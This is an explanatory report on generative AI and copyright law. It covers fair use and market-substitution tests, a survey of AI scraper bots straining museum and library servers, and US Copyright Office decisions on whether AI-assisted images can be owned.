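Belcher's 2023 panel was about opening heritage collections, but she began by asking what copyright means for the works that go into a model. Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher, was worried about competition and used his mother as an example. If she puts 40 oil paintings of a beach in Maine on her website, somebody who studies them is doing research, but somebody who uses them to build a tool that makes a thousand beach pictures in her style is competing with her. Salvaggio thought the two uses called for different rules.

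Dave Hansen, executive director of Authors Alliance, thought the courts were right to let people copy works to extract facts and ideas, and that judges should look at the outputs rather than the copying. He called copyright a blunt instrument because it covers almost everything people write and the damages can be very high. Without fair use, copyright would also threaten researchers who look for signs of disease in medical images or study how police officers talk to people in body-camera footage. Rebekah Tweed of the nonprofit All Tech Is Human was more eager for new legislation.

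Hansen's warning applies to a rule against all copying. A rule that depended on whether the result competes with the original would treat his researchers and Salvaggio's picture tool differently, because a sociology paper doesn't substitute for the footage.

The Supreme Court had moved in this direction four months earlier, in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*. Sprigman (2025) gives the history in *Copyright, Meet Antitrust*. In 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid $400 to use Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of Prince once, as a reference for an illustration. Andy Warhol made 16 works from the photograph. After Prince died in 2016, the magazine's parent company paid the Warhol Foundation $10,000 to put a different one of those works on a cover, and paid Goldsmith nothing.

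The Court reasoned that a picture with the same purpose as the original is more likely to replace it. It ruled for Goldsmith only on the magazine license, not on other uses of Warhol's portraits.

Sprigman likes the focus on competition but thinks the Court guessed at the answer. Shops sell both Coke and milk to thirsty people, he points out, and few of those people would take one for the other. A magazine editor who wants a bright pop-art cover may have no use for a black-and-white photograph. Antitrust lawyers have a way to check, called the hypothetical-monopolist test:

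1. Start with one product, such as Starbucks packaged coffee, and imagine that its price rises by about 5% for at least a year.
2. If so many buyers would switch to Peet's that the increase would lose money, Peet's is in the same market.
3. Imagine that one company sells both, and ask the same question about Dunkin'.
4. Stop when the increase would be profitable. The market consists of the products included so far.

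The test works best with records of past prices and sales. Without them, lawyers can use a looser method from the Supreme Court's 1962 *Brown Shoe* decision and look at what the products are for, who buys them and what people in the trade think. A court used such evidence in 2000 to find that loose-leaf tobacco and moist snuff were in separate markets. Magazine editors would be the obvious witnesses for Goldsmith's photograph.

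Sprigman would change the method in three ways to suit copyright. The 5% could be higher for works that are expensive to create, such as films, because copyright exists partly to let owners recover that expense. Courts should also consider lawful alternatives. If editors can already choose among many photographs of Prince, Warhol's portrait may not affect what Goldsmith can charge. Finally, courts should ask why buyers would switch. If they would accept any picture of Prince, copying Goldsmith's lighting did not harm her.

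These ideas could be most useful for the fourth factor. That factor has always concerned the market, but Sprigman argues that courts never developed a systematic way to measure whether one work replaces another. He also thinks *Warhol* has largely merged the first and fourth factors when the defendant claims a transformative use.

Sprigman expects a more rigorous analysis to help defendants modestly. But his test can also help plaintiffs. Sellers with market power tend to raise prices until customers start to leave, so a further 5% increase can make even a poor substitute look like a competitor. Antitrust lawyers treat this as a mistake, but Sprigman accepts the high starting price because copyright is meant to allow it. Menell and Mtima (2024), in *Exploring the Economic, Social, and Moral Justice Ramifications of the Warhol Decision*, also read the case as much less friendly to copiers.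 In their view, it restored the owner's right to control adaptations, which the "transformative" label had weakened.

Sprigman admits that competition cannot explain every case. An unauthorized Zulu translation of an English novel would take almost no sales from the original, yet a court would probably still rule against the translator, because the statute gives the copyright owner the right to make adaptations, including translations.

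Sprigman's essay does not discuss generative AI, but its tests could supply the evidence of lost sales that the authors in *Kadrey* lacked. An economist could check whether readers buy fewer romances by human authors when generated ones get cheaper, although subscriptions that bundle thousands of books would hide some of the prices. Even if this test proved market dilution, developers might use the last of his three changes to argue that the dilution doesn't count. Readers may switch because both books have a brooding stranger and a happy ending, and nobody owns those ideas.

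The center and the Copyright Society held an event on the essay on 23 April 2025. The announcement pictures Sprigman and Joachim Steinberg. On 17 October he joined Erich Andersen, Kristelia García, Katrina Geddes and Guy Rub on a panel at the center's *Conspicuous Consumers* (2025) symposium to discuss how to understand the consumer when assessing competition in fair use.

### The bots that collect the data

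In late 2024 some museums, libraries and archives reported that bots were overwhelming their servers. A bot is a program that downloads what it finds on a website and follows the links to more. Weinberg investigated the problem for the GLAM-E Lab, a joint project of the center and the University of Exeter, according to the Museums Association's *AI scraper bots are disrupting online collections, report finds* (2025).

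In April 2025 the lab sent a short survey to mailing lists for people who work on digital collections. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (Weinberg, 2025) reports 43 responses from Europe, North America and Oceania. The responses came from large national libraries, small community organizations and companies that host collections for others. The lab followed up with nine live interviews and eight by email.

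| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Has your traffic increased? (43 respondents) | Yes 39, not sure 2, unclear 2 |
| Are bots the reason? (the 39 with more traffic) | Yes 27, maybe 7, no 3, could not measure 2 |
| Are you taking measures against bots? (43 respondents) | Yes 32, no 7, unsure or reviewing 4 |

The bots tend to arrive in swarms and then leave. One collection got about 500 visits on a normal day and around 10,000 about once a month. At another, the server went from under a quarter of its capacity to 100% within minutes. The staff restarted it, but the bots filled it again immediately and were gone less than 20 minutes later.

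Bots also cost more to serve than human visitors. A person browsing a museum's website looks at a picture for a few seconds and may click one link, while a bot may download every version of the picture and follow all the links at once. Bots also request obscure pages. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages where it can deliver them cheaply, but has to fetch the rest from its main data center. It found that bots caused 65% of its most expensive traffic. The University of North Carolina's library received about 15 searches for "Finnish" and "music" in November 2024 and 11,329 on 4 December alone.

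Bots also distort visitor statistics. One institution's first report for March 2025 showed a million visits, but only 125,000 remained after staff filtered out suspected bots. Other institutions noticed bots but had no real trouble with them.

None of the remedies worked everywhere:

- **Asking bots to stay away.** Websites can list off-limits pages in a file called robots.txt, but many AI bots ignored it.
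- **Blocking.** Firewalls were among the most effective measures, but they also shut out people. Some institutions blocked all visitors from Singapore, Hong Kong or Brazil.
- **Commercial protection.** Many institutions used Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic. Several saw clear improvements, but one collection's filter mistook a school for a bot.
- **More servers.** These cost money. One hosting company raised its fees by 10%.
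- **Logins.** These would probably keep out many bots, but most institutions disliked them because they want their collections open to everyone.

Weinberg thinks an updated robots.txt may be the best way forward. That is optimistic, given how many bots ignore the current one, and the approach depends on companies seeing an advantage in obeying it. He suggests that institutions could offer better access to companies that comply.

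The survey shows that the problem is widespread but doesn't measure how common it is. Weinberg acknowledges that institutions with bot trouble were more likely to respond. He also says the 27 respondents blamed AI training bots, but the question was only about "bot traffic", and some of them also complained about search engine bots. Many bots hide their identity, so even a careful administrator often has to guess. A survey by the Confederation of Open Access Repositories, published the same month, found similar disruption among its members.

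A ruling that training is fair use would not solve this problem, because fair use determines whether a copyright owner can object to a copy, not who pays for the server that delivers it. A ruling against fair use would not help much either. Many works in these collections are too old for copyright, so nobody needs a license to copy them. Weinberg also found no evidence that a collection's license affected the bots' behavior. Such a ruling could even make the problem worse, because developers who had to pay for newer work would have more reason to send their bots to free collections. Source.Plus, for example, took its 37 million images from libraries and museums.

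## Can anyone own what a generative model produces?

Dincer, Karr, Schultz and Weinberg answer "Probably Not" for somebody who only types a prompt, and US law still supports them. Only a human can be an author, and the Copyright Office thinks a prompt alone gives the user too little control over the result. But people can own what they add to a model's output and how they arrange that output, which the explainer's short answer obscures. Nobody owns a style, so a user may ask for a picture in a living artist's style, but a close copy of a particular picture can still infringe copyright.

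### Why the explainer says "Probably Not"

Normally a work belongs to its author or the author's employer. In Knowing Machines' *When I use GenAI, do I own any of the outputs?*, Dincer and colleagues explain that this rule doesn't work for most outputs because the Copyright Office considers them made by a machine, which cannot be an author. They add that copyright exists to encourage people to create, and software needs no encouragement. Courts had already refused to treat a monkey or a divine spirit as an author.

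If a picture has no author, it has no copyright, and anybody may copy it. At "Users are creators", a panel the Engelberg Center hosted on 13 September 2023, Kayvan Ghaffari advised artists to read a tool's terms of use first, because the terms may name the company as the creator. Ghaffari was general counsel of MakersPlace, an online market for digital art. His advice is sensible, but terms of use can only divide up whatever rights exist and cannot create a copyright.

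Dincer and colleagues make an exception for users who show that they directly shaped the expression or look of the output. Supplying concepts, or even specifications, is not enough. The point about encouragement doesn't help much here, because a person who spends weeks on prompts may well need encouragement. Whether that person can own the output depends on their control over its expression or look.

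### Thaler v. Perlmutter: an image with no human author

The courts have settled only the easiest case, in which the applicant claims no human contribution. In November 2018 Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied on those terms to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", naming his program, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The Copyright Office refused, and a district court upheld the refusal in August 2023. The federal appeals court in Washington agreed in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

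The appeals court relied on the wording of the Copyright Act. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to a widow, widower or children, which makes no sense for a machine. Thaler's side, the Artificial Inventor Project, argued that corporations have counted as authors for more than a century. The court answered that a human being must write or draw the work "in the first instance", as an employee does when a company owns the employee's drawing.

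Knowing Machines' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* was revised on 13 March 2025, five days before the appeal was decided, and describes the appeal as pending. This matters little because the explainer correctly predicted the result. But the judges expressly left open how much a person must contribute when using AI as a tool, which is what most users want to know.

### Three registrations

Kris Kashtanova wrote the text of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, generated its pictures with the image tool Midjourney, then cropped and arranged them. The US Copyright Office registered the comic, but canceled the registration because it had not excluded the AI-generated material. Knowing Machines' *Registration of “Zarya of the Dawn”* describes the replacement, which covers the text and the selection and arrangement of words and pictures, but not the individual pictures. *Zarya of the Dawn Expands Copyright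 Standards for AI-Generated Art* quotes the Office, which thought Midjourney users had too little control to be the "master mind" behind an image. So Kashtanova could stop somebody from reprinting the comic, but probably not from putting one of its generated landscapes on a T-shirt.

**Théâtre D'opéra Spatial.** Jason Allen's picture won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the steps he took:

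1. He entered text prompts at least 624 times, and Midjourney returned four images each time.
2. He chose one image, asked for four variations of it and picked the one he liked.
3. He enlarged that image, corrected flaws in Photoshop and enlarged it again with another AI program.

Allen's application did not mention AI. The Office found out from the news and asked for his prompts, but he would only describe them in general terms. The examiner agreed that his edits were original and offered to register those if he disclaimed the generated image. Allen refused, so the Office rejected the application and then upheld its decision twice. It reasoned that Midjourney does not follow a prompt as a direct instruction. The result depends largely on the training data and on the random "noise" that the program gradually turns into a picture.

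The explainer's answer on ownership is misleading about why the Copyright Office refused to register Allen's picture. Dincer and colleagues write there that the Office denied him "any copyright" because none of his 600 prompts had contributed anything specific to the picture. Their separate case page, Knowing Machines' *Registration of "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial"*, gives the immediate reason, Allen's refusal to disclaim the generated material. The main answer does not mention that a one-line disclaimer would probably have got him a certificate.

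To produce the image *SURYAST*, Ankit Sahni, an intellectual property lawyer in New Delhi, gave an app called RAGHAV his own photograph of a sunset, a copy of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, and a number that set how strongly to apply the painting's style. He did not change the result. He first listed the app as a co-author, then described it as a tool like a camera. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register SURYAST* (2023), the review board replied that RAGHAV had determined the colors and where to put the clouds and the building. The board found that choosing one number was too trivial to count as authorship and that nobody can own the idea of a sunset in Van Gogh's style.

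Sahni sued on 8 May 2026. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) suggests that he may have a better case than Allen because his own photograph is visible in the final picture. The board treated the photograph as a separate work, and Sahni keeps whatever copyright he has in it. Even if he wins, he probably won't own the brushstrokes that RAGHAV added.

Other countries have treated the same picture differently. India registered it in November 2020 with the app as co-author, according to Managing IP's *India recognises AI as co-author of copyrighted artwork*. Canada also registered it with an AI author, and CIPPIC (2025), a Canadian public interest law clinic, has asked a court to strike out or correct the registration. Some Chinese courts are more willing than the US to recognize authorship through prompts. *China GenAI Litigation Update* (2026) describes recent decisions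 that treat an output as the user's work if the user's inputs were original enough.

### What the Copyright Office decided in 2025

In January 2025 the US Copyright Office published a report on which AI-assisted works copyright protects. It concluded that purely generated material is not protected, but that a person who uses AI as a tool keeps the copyright in their own contribution. That contribution can be a human-made work still visible in the output, or a creative arrangement or modification of generated material. The Office also thought that Congress did not need to change the law.

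*Testimony of Shira Perlmutter* (Perlmutter, 2026) repeated the report's conclusion that prompts alone are unlikely to be enough "given the state of generative AI technology at the time". Perlmutter, who heads the Office, promised more guidance on disclaimers later in 2026.

The same month, the Office registered "A Single Piece of American Cheese", a picture made entirely from generated material. Kent Keirsey, the head of the AI image company Invoke, made it with about 35 rounds of inpainting, in which the user marks one part of a picture and the model redraws only that part. The Office refused at first, but reversed its decision after he sent a time-lapse video of the process. The registration covers how he selected and arranged the pieces, but not the pieces themselves.

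Keirsey took far fewer steps than Allen, but he could show which parts he had put where. His case is the clearest sign that "Probably Not" needs an update. The 4 December 2023 version is right for somebody who types a prompt and keeps the first picture, but it understates the chance of ownership for somebody who builds a picture piece by piece.

From the start of 2023 to 11 December that year, the Office granted about 100 applications that disclaimed AI material. By May 2026 the total had passed 7,000. These registrations exclude the AI-generated parts of the works. They also depend on applicants being honest about what they used, and Allen's first application left out his use of AI.

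### Should a prompt be enough?

Allen has sued the Office too. He argues that he had "a very high degree of direct creative involvement" in the picture, according to Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler*. He compares himself to a photographer, who gets a copyright even when much of what the camera records is due to chance. On the 2023 panel, Jennie Rose Halperin, director of the center's Library Futures project, similarly wondered why somebody who writes an algorithm should have a weaker claim than somebody who clicks a shutter.

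The Office answers with cases about people who commission work. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman told programmers what her company needed, and the court held that this did not make her an author of the program. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a man gave a printing firm detailed directions for combining several maps, and the court held that he could be the author because the printer had merely carried out his instructions. The Office compares Allen to the woman in *S.O.S.* because Midjourney filled in everything his words left open.

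The comparison with photography is Allen's best argument, because a landscape photographer doesn't control the clouds either. But the photographer chooses where to stand, what to include and when to press the button, and the camera records what is in front of it. Allen described a picture and waited to see what Midjourney would produce. This difference could shrink, because image models now follow detailed instructions much better than Midjourney did in 2022. A user who dictates the place, shape and color of every object would have a good claim to be treated like the man with the maps.

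Heather Timm, an artist on the panel, made the objection by comparing prompts to the way many rich and popular artists work, supplying a vision and a color palette while students do the painting. "Tell me how it's different than a prompt," she said. She was talking about art rather than law, and on those terms her point is hard to answer. The legal difference is that the students are human authors, so their work has a copyright that the artist can obtain by employing them or by contract, while a model has no copyright to transfer.

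An audience member asked whether hours spent choosing the best image should count toward ownership. Ghaffari doubted it, though he thought an artist could own a creative sequence of images. The moderator, lawyer Scott Sholder, added that US copyright does not reward hard work as such. He also said that a prompt may have its own copyright. "Squirrel riding a bicycle" is too short, but a little story about the squirrel's journey could qualify, and the picture might then count as an adaptation of the story. He said nobody had tested this in court.

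Ghaffari had noticed that artists were publishing videos of their process to answer people who thought AI art was too easy. Keirsey's registration suggests that such videos are also useful as legal evidence. But not every artist wants copyright protection. Timm said the law made her want to release everything under CC0. Halperin thought the real problem was artists' insecure working conditions and suggested a universal basic income.

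Both sides in Allen's case finished their written arguments in early 2026. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* identifies the judge as William Martínez, and in May IP & Media Law Updates still described his ruling as forthcoming. Allen could win and still not get a copyright. He and Sahni both claim that the Office acted arbitrarily, so a judge could simply tell it to examine their applications again.

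### Style, characters and copies

Dincer and colleagues answer "Probably yes" to the title question of Knowing Machines' *Is GenAI allowed to produce outputs "in the style of" a human artist*. Copyright protects particular works, not styles, methods or genres. The painter of Maine beaches from the 2023 symposium could object to a copy of one of her 40 paintings, but not to a new picture of a beach with similar light.

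Trademark law and the right of publicity also give artists a little help. Trademark law can protect a style that is part of an artist's brand, but only if most consumers connect the style with the artist by name and the outputs confuse them about who made what. The right of publicity lets people control commercial use of their name, image and identity, but generally not of the works they create. A singer could use it against a fake recording of her voice, but probably not against a new song that merely uses her kind of melody. This right varies by state. The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right against unauthorized digital replicas of a person, but it was still a bill when Perlmutter testified in May 2026.

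Some artists copy existing images on purpose, a practice called appropriation, which makes the boundary harder to draw. The Engelberg Center discussed appropriation at "Art Beyond Copyright," an event it held on 21 February 2024 with Columbia University's Center for Comparative Media and the journal *Grey Room*, which was launching a special issue of the same name. Schultz spoke alongside Johanna Burton, then director of the Museum of Contemporary Art in Los Angeles, and Xiyin Tang of UCLA School of Law. Noam Elcott, an art historian at Columbia, and Amy Adler of NYU moderated.

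Characters have much stronger protection than styles. Center for Art Law's *Framing the Future* (2025) describes the lawsuit Disney and Universal filed against Midjourney in June 2025 over generated images of characters such as Darth Vader and the Minions. A user who asks for an unknown villain in the style of a space film is borrowing a genre, but a requested picture of Darth Vader can infringe even if it matches no frame of any film, because copyright also protects sufficiently distinctive characters. The user would gain no copyright in that picture and could still be liable for it.

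A freelance artist also sued the publisher Hachette, claiming it had used AI to turn his art into covers for Sandra Brown's novels. A New York judge dismissed the claims, at least for now, because the artist had not shown substantial similarity between his art and the covers, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*.

In December 2025, Judge Stein allowed claims that ChatGPT's outputs infringe copyright to proceed in the New York litigation (Sookman, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*). He also allowed a trademark claim over outputs that put a publisher's famous name on text the publisher had not written.
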